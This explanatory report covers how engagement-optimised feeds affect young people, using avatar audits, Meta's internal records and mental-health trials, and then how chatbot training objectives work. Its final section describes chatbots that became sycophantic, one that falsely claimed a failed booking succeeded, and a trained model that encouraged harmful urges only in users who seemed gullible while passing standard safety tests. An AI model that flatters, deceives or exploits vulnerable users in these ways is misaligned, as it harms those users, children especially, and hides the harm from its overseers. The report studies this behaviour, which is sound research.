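A small difference can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose a girl's feed starts as half shark videos and half pranks. She finishes 50 per cent of the shark videos and 60 per cent of the pranks, and the app sets each new mix in proportion to the videos she finished. After five rounds, 71 per cent of her feed is pranks, and after ten rounds it is 86 per cent, although her tastes haven't changed. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found a similar drift in a simulation, where the systems' estimate of users' tastes moved away from the original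 one.

A user can try to steer the loop by skipping tempting videos. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extended the two-selves model to find out when this pays off. The user gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later, so it depends on how far ahead she looks. In the hardest case, other users' liking for the tempting videos dominates what the feed shows by default. She must then look further ahead than this number of recommendations:

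value of the better video / (value of the better video − value of the tempting one)

If the values are 10 and 8, she must look more than five recommendations ahead. A user who looks less far ahead watches the tempting videos, and the feed keeps supplying them. A "not interested" button makes it easier to steer the feed. If the tempting video holds her twice as long as the better one and the button takes almost no effort, the threshold falls to just over three. But on most platforms only a few per cent of people use such controls, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Shirali did not model children, but if they look less far ahead than adults, as the experiments with money suggest, fewer of them could steer a feed.

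Evidence from X is consistent with such a loop. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the study of X users that 404 Media reported. It found that posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified tended to conflict with users' stated values, with a correlation of −0.15. The researchers suspect a loop in which replying to disagreeable posts brings more of them, but they have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch. In a repeat of the study, the ranking slightly favoured Republicans' values.

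### The case for engagement

Feeds that ignore engagement also have problems. In 2020, researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to roughly chronological feeds. Cunningham and colleagues report that, over three months, these users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. The share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, partly because the normal feeds had used measures of quality as well as engagement.

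People spent less time on the chronological feeds, but that proves the feeds were worse only if we assume revealed preference. Retention is better evidence because, in the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so people who keep coming back probably get something from it. Several platforms told the workshop that users with chronological feeds came back less, and that the effect lasted for months or years. The argument from retention is weaker for a teenager who opens an app despite expecting to regret it.

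Personalisation can also benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues found substantial gains from personalised rankings compared with showing everyone the bestsellers, though some users gained much more than others. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) found in theory and simulations that ranking by engagement alone can greatly reduce the value users get. But because a feed shows many items, a company may be able to mix in a few that users might value highly and lose little engagement.

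Over longer periods, the two goals sometimes converge. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality measures from a random group's feeds, activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Companies typically run launch tests for one or two weeks, which would have been misleading in both cases.

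Experiments also suggest that any average harm is small. Changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean platforms have no effect, and that the average can be small even when a few people are strongly affected, such as users with eating disorders whose feeds fill with diet videos.

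### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested revealed preference by asking people about the posts in their own feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed participants both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

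| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |

The first two rows support both the critics of engagement and its defenders. Overall, people liked the engagement ranking's choices slightly more than the newest tweets, so it was not filling their feeds with things they didn't want. But for political tweets, the ranking did worse than date order. This difference between types of content is what we would expect from the comparison of crisps and salad.

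Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by that person's stated preferences. The resulting feed contained less anger and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, so following people's stated preferences has drawbacks too.

The participants were paid online workers, all aged 18 or over, who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single point in time. The results show that what adults engage with can differ from what they say they want, but they cannot show how large the gap is for a 14-year-old, or whether it is widest for videos about bodies, pranks or something else.

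## What do studies and company records show about feeds and young people?

Researchers posing as 13-year-olds have steered TikTok's feed towards sad videos and videos about suicide within hours, and Meta's own research found signs of problematic use in almost a fifth of teenagers on Instagram. In trials, people who cut down on social media became slightly less depressed, but few of them were minors. Hardly any research on minors separates the effect of what a feed is optimised for from the effect of using social media at all.

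### Ten avatars in Mexico

In an avatar audit, researchers run accounts posing as children and record what the service shows those accounts. No child has to see the material, and the researchers know exactly what each account did before each video appeared.

Revealing Reality's *Exploring what children can see on social media in Mexico* (2026), an audit that the 5Rights Foundation published in June, began with interviews of 12 children, all of whom used accounts with a false age of over 18. The researchers therefore built two avatars for each of five themes, one with the adult age a child had given the platform and one with the child's real age. The themes were mental health, sexual content, violence, eating disorders and "buchona" culture, which glamorises life as a drug trafficker's wife.

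The five adult-age avatars ran on TikTok, Instagram or X for about five minutes a day over 12 days. For the first four days the researchers only scrolled. They then spent four days liking posts and following accounts that fitted the theme, and four days searching for related terms. The child-age avatars ran for two days and engaged with the themes much sooner.

One TikTok avatar was modelled on a 16-year-old girl who said she opened the app to distract herself but got "nothing but sad things". On the eighth day, after less than 40 minutes of use, TikTok showed the avatar its first video that explicitly mentioned suicide. By the tenth day, almost every video was about sadness, anxiety or hopelessness. X showed another avatar the uncensored corpse of a murdered singer after 15 minutes. The researchers had not yet liked anything, but the avatar already followed some of the accounts that a real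 14-year-old followed. On the avatar for eating disorders, eating-disorder content appeared only when the researchers searched for it.

The avatars' ages made less difference than the platforms' policies suggest. TikTok and Instagram blocked some searches or attached warnings to them, particularly for child-age avatars. But X showed violence to the child-age avatar at almost the same intensity as to the adult-age one.

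The researchers chose some of the children for having already seen this kind of content, and they ran no avatar with neutral interests for comparison. Revealing Reality acknowledges that the method shows "what can be shown – not what will be shown, how often". The fieldwork ended in February 2025, so it describes feeds from nearly two years ago.

### Amnesty's tests of TikTok

For its report *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International measured how much potentially harmful content TikTok recommended. With technical partners, it set up 40 automated accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya, and analysed 31 of them. Each ran for just under an hour a day for ten days. Some accounts rewatched videos with certain mental health terms or hashtags and skipped the rest, while comparison accounts showed no interest in the subject. After five or six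 hours, almost half of the videos shown to the first group were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as the comparison accounts received.

TikTok responded by pointing to measures such as help resources for certain searches and an option to refresh the feed. Two years later, Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the exercise in France, where European law now required TikTok to reduce risks to children. A researcher ran three accounts by hand for three to four hours each, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. Within 20 minutes, all three feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Within three hours, all three had shown videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

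The researchers then tested how strongly TikTok reacts to what a viewer watches. They replayed parts of one account's viewing history on new automated accounts, waited 30 minutes, and collected 201 recommendations from each. They didn't watch or skip any of these, so collecting them did not change the feed further. Sad videos made up almost 13 per cent of the recommendations when they were 4.9 per cent of the replayed history, and 16 per cent when they were 7.6 per cent of it.

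| Amnesty test | Accounts | When measured | Share of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, automated, US and Kenya | Sample from 31 | First hour | 17% potentially harmful |
| 2023, automated, US and Kenya | Sample from 31 | Tenth hour | 44% potentially harmful |
| 2023, by hand, Philippines | 1 | From minute 12 | 58% potentially harmful |
| 2023, by hand, US | 1 | From the 20th video | 57% about mental health |
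| 2023, by hand, Kenya | 1 | Minutes 20 to 60 | 72% about mental health struggles |
| 2025, automated, France | 12 | After the replayed history | Up to 21.4% depressive or about self-harm |

The figure of 4.9 per cent makes TikTok look more sensitive than it may be. The original account rewatched videos on mental health in general, not only sad ones, and skipped everything else, so it showed a much stronger interest than one video in twenty would indicate. Self-harm content, by contrast, made up a smaller share of the recommendations than of the viewing history, although its share of the recommendations rose as the accounts watched more of it. The smaller share may be due to TikTok's safeguards, or there may be fewer such videos to recommend.

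The two automated tests sent the feed different signals, so the lower maximum in 2025 doesn't show that TikTok had improved. Some videos from the hand-run account had also disappeared by the time the researchers replayed its history. Amnesty International cautions that 12 accounts is a small sample. It invited TikTok to comment on its findings, but the company did not respond before publication.

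### How far avatars resemble children

Amnesty's accounts rewatched every sad video and skipped all the others, which few children do. These audits therefore show how a feed reacts to a strong and consistent signal. They are most relevant to children who are already low and keep watching sad videos, but they can't show how many such children there are.

In other ways the avatars understate what a child might see. Amnesty's automated accounts didn't like, comment on or follow anything, and the Mexican avatars spent little time on their apps. Revealing Reality has recorded the TikTok feed of a 14-year-old boy who scrolls for an average of three and a half hours a day. The adult-age avatars in Mexico used their apps for less than a third of that over the whole 12 days.

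Comparing accounts of different ages gives better evidence about minors in particular. Eltaher and colleagues did this on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and found that harmful content appeared more often and sooner on accounts registered as 13-year-olds than on older users' accounts, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). But such results can date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time.

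### What teenagers say about their own feeds

The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* summarises research, published in two journals in 2026, in which 27 British adolescents aged 14 to 19 showed interviewers their TikTok and Instagram recommendations. They often said repetition mattered more than any single post. Content that had at first supported or entertained them could become a burden when the feed kept showing them more of it.

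Many understood how the ranking worked but still couldn't control it. They said that "not interested" buttons had little effect, that upsetting topics came back, and that the feed treated an angry reply as a sign of interest. Similarly, in a poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 in France, commissioned by Amnesty International, 69 per cent said they had tried to avoid toxic content, but only one in five said they had succeeded.

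The interviews suggest that a feed might do harm through the combined effect of many posts, which a moderator who checks posts one at a time would miss. With 27 participants and no comparison group, the interviews can't show how common the problem is. The participants also can't know how they would have felt with a different feed.

### Meta's internal research

Companies can measure how common a pattern is among millions of users, but they rarely publish the results. Some of Meta's results became public through a lawsuit by New Mexico. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled in August that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community as a whole.

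The judgment quotes "Late Night Use", an internal presentation from August 2022. The presentation estimated that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. It also found that 7.4 per cent used the app late at night, at times "likely displacing sleep for most people". Meta itself put the presentation in evidence, so it is hard to dismiss as one the state picked to embarrass the company.

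Both figures describe patterns of behaviour, not diagnosed conditions. They also don't establish the cause, since a teenager may open Instagram because they can't sleep. But they show that Meta could detect these patterns, and could have used them as well as time spent to judge changes to the feed.

Other documents concern Meta's reasons for its design choices. A May 2020 presentation called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens". It also included a diagram showing fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions leading to less time spent. In June 2023, Meta researchers reported that the youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives.

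The same 2023 presentation contains the most direct evidence about the feed's objective: "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." If this was accurate, predicted engagement influenced what teenagers saw more than what adults saw. The judgment doesn't give the weights, and the presentation predates the changes to teenagers' feeds that Meta agreed to in 2026.

### When the child is the item recommended

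Feeds usually select content for a child to see. But Instagram and Facebook also recommend accounts to follow or befriend, and some of those accounts belong to children. When the system recommends a child's account to an adult, it is ranking the child as an item for the adult to see.

An internal test in June 2019 found that people who followed minors' accounts would get recommendations for similar accounts, as well as photos of teenagers. According to the same document, "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". A groomer is an adult who builds a relationship with a child to abuse them.

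A system can produce this result even when its predictions are accurate. If it ranks accounts by how likely the user is to follow them, an adult who has followed twenty 13-year-old girls is likely to follow another, so her account gets a high score. The score does not measure whether the girl would benefit from the contact. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product "is very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in little girls.

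The 26 per cent figure would be more informative if New Mexico's First Judicial District Court had given the equivalent figure for ordinary adults. The judgment also quotes an employee who wrote in October 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 per cent of "violating adult/minor connections". That figure comes from an internal chat, so it is weaker evidence than the 2019 test, but the problem doesn't depend on exact percentages. Research on children's screen time or viewing history would miss it, because the system can recommend a child when she isn't using the app.

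### Surveys of use and mental health

Most research on social media and young people's mental health compares heavier users with lighter ones. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combined 24 studies of adolescents and young adults. It found an average correlation of about 0.22 between risk factors on social networks and mental disorders, which accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation between people.

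The results behind the average also vary widely, and almost all of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Given the spread reported in the meta-analysis, the true correlation in a similar new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about 0.45. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations.

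None of these correlations shows what causes what. The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a review by a committee of American experts, explains that social media may affect teenagers' health, but their health may also affect how much they use it. A third factor, such as family income, could influence both. "Use" also covers different activities, from late-night scrolling to talking with friends, so good and bad effects may cancel out in the average.

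*Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* used a survey of 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England, to estimate how daily limits on screen time might change the number of pupils with serious mental health symptoms. The researchers based these estimates on the link between screen time and symptoms, adjusted for factors such as sex, ethnicity and deprivation. They are reliable only if screen time causes the symptoms.

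### Trials of cutting down

Randomised trials can settle the direction of influence, because chance decides who cuts down on social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials with 1,491 participants. Those who reduced or gave up social media had fewer symptoms of depression than those who didn't, by 0.25 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41) after an adjustment for unpublished results. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who cut down had fewer symptoms than about 60 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

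This is the best evidence that social media use can worsen depressive symptoms. One weakness is that participants knew whether they had cut down, so expecting to feel better may have led some to report fewer symptoms.

Studies without a comparison group can give more striking numbers. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025) followed 373 young adults. Those who took a week off social media reported 24.8 per cent less depression, 16.1 per cent less anxiety and 14.5 per cent less insomnia. Some may have joined during a bad week and would have improved anyway. Their total screen time rose slightly during the break, so any benefit from the break didn't come from spending less time on screens.

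Evidence on minors is more limited. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the 2026 plan for a new trial, notes that many earlier trials were short and that relatively few included anyone under 18. Researchers also usually asked participants to cut down alone. A girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay may miss their plans and jokes, but if they all leave, they may see more of each other. The new trial will therefore randomise whole groups of friends.

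Getting teenagers to cut down on media use is difficult. *Problematic Social Media Use Interventions for Mental Health Outcomes in Adolescents*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which families agreed on household rules for media. The adolescents' sleep, physical activity and depression didn't change significantly. But neither did their media use, so the study couldn't show whether using less would have helped.

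### The dispute over causation

In 2024 the National Academies committee concluded that the research did not show that social media was changing the health of adolescents as a whole. Meta submitted the committee's report as evidence in the New Mexico case, but in 2026 the court found that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of a youth mental health crisis in the state.

The committee asked what published research could establish about young people in general, while the court asked whether the weight of all the evidence, including clinicians' testimony and Meta's internal documents, showed that Meta had contributed to harm in one state. Under New Mexico law, a cause doesn't have to be the only explanation for a harm.

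Jean Twenge, a witness for the state, testified that most studies following adolescents over time confirm that social media use leads to depression. But a National Academies committee reported that studies of social media and sadness over time had largely found small effects or none. The committee accepted that some adolescents come to harm, and also pointed to benefits, such as support for LGBTQ+ teenagers who lack it offline.

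The largest estimates in the judgment come from another of the state's witnesses, Zachary Ward, who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils and reviewed the medical literature. He estimated that 21 per cent of those aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern wouldn't have had it without social media. For symptoms of depression his figure was 26 per cent. Such a figure is an attributable fraction, and the standard formula for one is:

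attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the share of children exposed, and R is how many times as likely exposure makes the problem. Suppose half of children use social media heavily and this makes them 1.5 times as likely to be depressed. The fraction is then 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent. If half of the extra risk is due to something else, such as trouble at home, R falls to 1.25 and the fraction to 11 per cent. Ward adjusted for the other factors the survey recorded, but could not adjust for factors it left out.

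Three expert witnesses for Meta testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. The court rejected their analysis as too "restrictive" and noted that none of them regularly treats patients. Their lack of regular clinical work is a weak reason to prefer Ward, since Ward appeared as an expert in computational decision science and health science. The court's better argument was that the evidence should be considered as a whole. Surveys, trials and clinical reports have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

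A lack of population-level evidence of harm also doesn't reliably show that there is none. When nearly every teenager uses social media, researchers have few non-users to compare them with. The National Academies report gives the example of a population made up entirely of smokers, in which smoking couldn't explain much about who gets lung cancer.

The evidence makes it likely that social media use worsens depressive symptoms in some young people, but it doesn't show precisely how many. The trials are the strongest evidence of causation, but they mostly tested older participants for short periods. Ward's percentages are reliable only if the survey behind them captured every important difference between heavy and light users.

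### Using social media versus being ranked for engagement

Even a perfect trial of quitting Instagram wouldn't reveal what the feed's objective does. Someone who quits gives up the ranking, but also friends' messages, photos of parties, arguments and the habit of reaching for the phone. The total effect has two parts:

effect of an engagement-ranked feed compared with no social media = effect of a neutral feed compared with no social media + effect of engagement ranking compared with a neutral feed

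Suppose engagement-ranked social media worsens depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations. If the neutral feed accounts for 0.20 of this and the ranking for 0.05, a new objective would help only a little. If the figures are reversed, a new objective would remove most of the harm, and teenagers could keep the app. Trials in which people cut down their use don't show which case is true. Neither do Ward's estimates, because they concern social media as a whole.

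The avatar audits examine ranking, but they measure what appears on the screen, not how a child feels afterwards. They also compare different viewers on the same ranking system, whereas the question is how one viewer would fare under different systems. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the European Commission's science service, traces a path from companies' business models, through design features and psychological mechanisms, to users' wellbeing. It calls both problematic use and the risks to wellbeing "potential" results of addictive design.

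None of the studies in this section randomly assigned minors to feeds with different objectives and then measured their sleep, mood or friendships. The closest experiments, such as the tests of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, had adult participants.

One reason is that small effects can only be detected reliably in large trials. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.25 therefore takes about 256 people per group. Changes to ranking have typically moved adults' wellbeing by less than 0.05, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 people per group. The ten trials that May and colleagues combined had fewer than 1,500 participants in total.

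Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking without its help, and Health Policy Watch's *Youth Social Media Restriction Gains Critical Momentum in European Union* reports that companies' limits on data leave academics dependent on correlations. Meta controls Instagram's ranking and has many young users to study, including 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico alone in March 2024. But Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified for the state, found that Meta commonly relied on very short-term experiments, which would miss harms that develop slowly.

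## What are chatbots trained to maximise, and what does that do to young users?

Developers train a chatbot first to predict text and then to write answers that people or other AI models rate highly. They may also train it on users' ratings and test new versions partly by how much people use them. None of these targets measures whether a conversation was good for a child, and each can favour flattery or a show of affection. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after training had made the chatbot too flattering. Many adolescents seem to prefer a chatbot that talks like a friend, but researchers know little about how using one for months affects them.

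### How a chatbot gets its objective

A feed selects from posts that already exist, whereas a chatbot composes each reply. It runs on a large language model, which is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and tests the models in ChatGPT:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in existing text.
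2. They train it further on examples of ideal answers, which people or other models have written.
3. They give the model prompts, score its answers with several reward signals, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning.
4. They try the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test. They compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns.

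In next-word prediction, the usual penalty for each word is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the text is "I am here for you" and the model gives "you" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, it is 0.7. Minimising this penalty doesn't favour affection over any other style. But a model that can predict novels, forums and private-sounding messages can also produce the language people use to comfort, flatter and court each other, and later training can reinforce that language.

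The reward signals often come from comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers then fit a score r to each answer, commonly with this formula:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If raters pick answer A over answer B half the time, the two scores are equal. If they pick A 73 per cent of the time, A's score is higher by 1. Raters who like to hear that they are right will raise the scores of agreeable answers. This can make the model sycophantic, meaning it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of truth or their interests. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that training on human ratings contributes to sycophancy, but consider it unclear how much comes from the ratings and how much from the original training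 text.

OpenAI lists several things it tries to measure with its reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. As in a feed, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose raters' scores have a weight of 1, and a 14-year-old girl writes that her friends have left her out and that she never wants to speak to them again.

| Answer | Raters' score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if thumbs-up has weight 0.5 | Total if thumbs-up has weight 1 |
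|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests asking one friend what happened | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Agrees that her friends don't deserve her | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.20 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight of a thumbs-up passes 0.75. Such a change in a feed would alter which post comes first, but in training it alters the model itself, which will then tend to write agreeable answers to other users and about other problems.

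The A/B test can favour a version that users become attached to, as well as one that flatters them. A version that people use more will look better on usage patterns, whether they return because it solved their problem or because they have come to depend on it. OpenAI names the measures in its account but doesn't say how much each one counts.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version.

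The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had given a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

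Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. Users in the A/B test also seemed to like the new version, though a test that measures approval can't reveal that a model is too sycophantic. OpenAI sided with the users and later said this was "the wrong call".

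OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as a reason to block its launch, even when A/B tests look good, and planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should penalise advice that people later regret, but a lonely 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night might be satisfied with it for a long time. OpenAI's account doesn't separate younger users from older ones, so it is unclear whether the update affected the two groups differently.

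### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model only on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with new ones. They wrote 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

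| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| User tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as drug use | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| User wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking worked, or question the trip |
| User is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
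| User asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

In the experiment most relevant to children, only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful answers. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and continued to advise everyone else properly. Williams and colleagues found that the result held with different hints, even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A model gets the highest total reward by giving each group what that group rewards, so it needs only some clue to tell them apart.

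This kind of harm is easy to miss in averages. Even if the model gave bad advice in every conversation with the susceptible users, a tester who sampled users at random would see it only about once in 50 conversations. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

The researchers' remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and instead tried to talk users out of their trips. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing.

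The experiments show that training on users' approval can teach a model to exploit people, but they don't measure how often commercial training does so. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they describe their setup for risky decisions as unrealistic. All the users were simulated, and none was explicitly a child. Companies such as OpenAI also combine users' ratings with other signals. Still, a 12-year-old's spelling, schoolwork and worries give a chatbot plenty of clues to her age. If children tend to reward answers that adults would reject, a model could learn to treat children differently without any developer intending it.

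### Which style do adolescents prefer?

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two conversations of nearly equal length in which a chatbot helps a pupil whose classmates have ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot talks like a friend and says, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, it is supportive but mentions that AI has no feelings and refers to what many students experience.

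| Preferred version | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Among those who favoured one version, 83 per cent of adolescents and 65 per cent of parents chose the relational one. These percentages leave out the 31 adolescents who were unsure or didn't want to talk to either chatbot. In the formula for raters' choices, the relational style leads by 1.6 points if adolescents are the raters and 0.6 if parents are. Training on either group's choices would make a model sound more like a friend, but the adolescents' choices would have a much stronger effect.

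The adolescents felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot, rating it 3.62 out of 5 compared with 2.83 for the other chatbot, and trusted it more, but they didn't find it significantly more helpful. A developer who asked young users only which chatbot they preferred would therefore see a clear preference for the relational one, even if users might report little difference in how much each had helped them.

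Adolescents who preferred the relational version tended to be more anxious and stressed than those who preferred the transparent one. Their average anxiety score was 51.3, compared with 44.9, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. Their parents also reported worse family relationships. The two groups didn't differ clearly in depressive symptoms.

The study tested first impressions, because the adolescents read about a single mild problem and never talked to either chatbot. The transparent chatbot was both more honest about what it was and more impersonal, so the adolescents may have disliked its tone rather than its honesty. If so, a warm chatbot that never claims to care might appeal to them just as much.

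### Loneliness, dependence and possible benefits

The largest experiment on prolonged use involved adults. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people with an average age of 40 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

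People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond five minutes, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

The results for the features that the researchers assigned at random are less alarming. People given the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 for text users, yet they were slightly less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This comparison leaves out any harm the voice might do by keeping people talking, and the benefits of both voices faded with heavier use. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been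 better off without one.

A 12-year-old's experience could differ because she is still learning how friendships work. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) argues in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* that adolescents need some friction with other people. When a friend disagrees or takes offence, a teenager learns that she misjudged the situation and has to adjust. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees offers less of this practice.

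The same report also describes benefits for adolescents, who can use a chatbot to get information, put a worry into words or rehearse a difficult conversation. This may matter most to those who are isolated or have no adult they trust. The experts whom Neugnot-Cerioli consulted had more confidence in chatbots that have a clear purpose and encourage contact with other people. For example, a girl benefits from practising an apology with a chatbot if she then makes it, but she may lose something if she keeps talking to the chatbot to avoid apologising.

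These conclusions rest mainly on consultations and workshops, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that research on chatbots' effects lags behind their use. But in a British survey the report cites, 64 per cent of those aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots. Thirty-five per cent felt that talking to one was like talking to a friend. The figure was 50 per cent among children with special educational needs or a condition requiring professional help.

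Figures on "AI companions", chatbots that act as friends or characters, are easy to misread. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of American teenagers turn to chatbots for companionship. The figure comes from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. But Kim and colleagues say that a survey with a similar result counted anyone who had ever used a companion, and that general chatbots qualified if teenagers used them to talk about their day. In that survey, about a third used companions for social relationships.

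### What the lawsuits say about design

Several American states allege that chatbot companies make their products seem human or caring so that people keep using them. Kentucky brought the first such case by a state in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). It accused Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk to customisable characters, of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. The complaint criticises the app's human-like design, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

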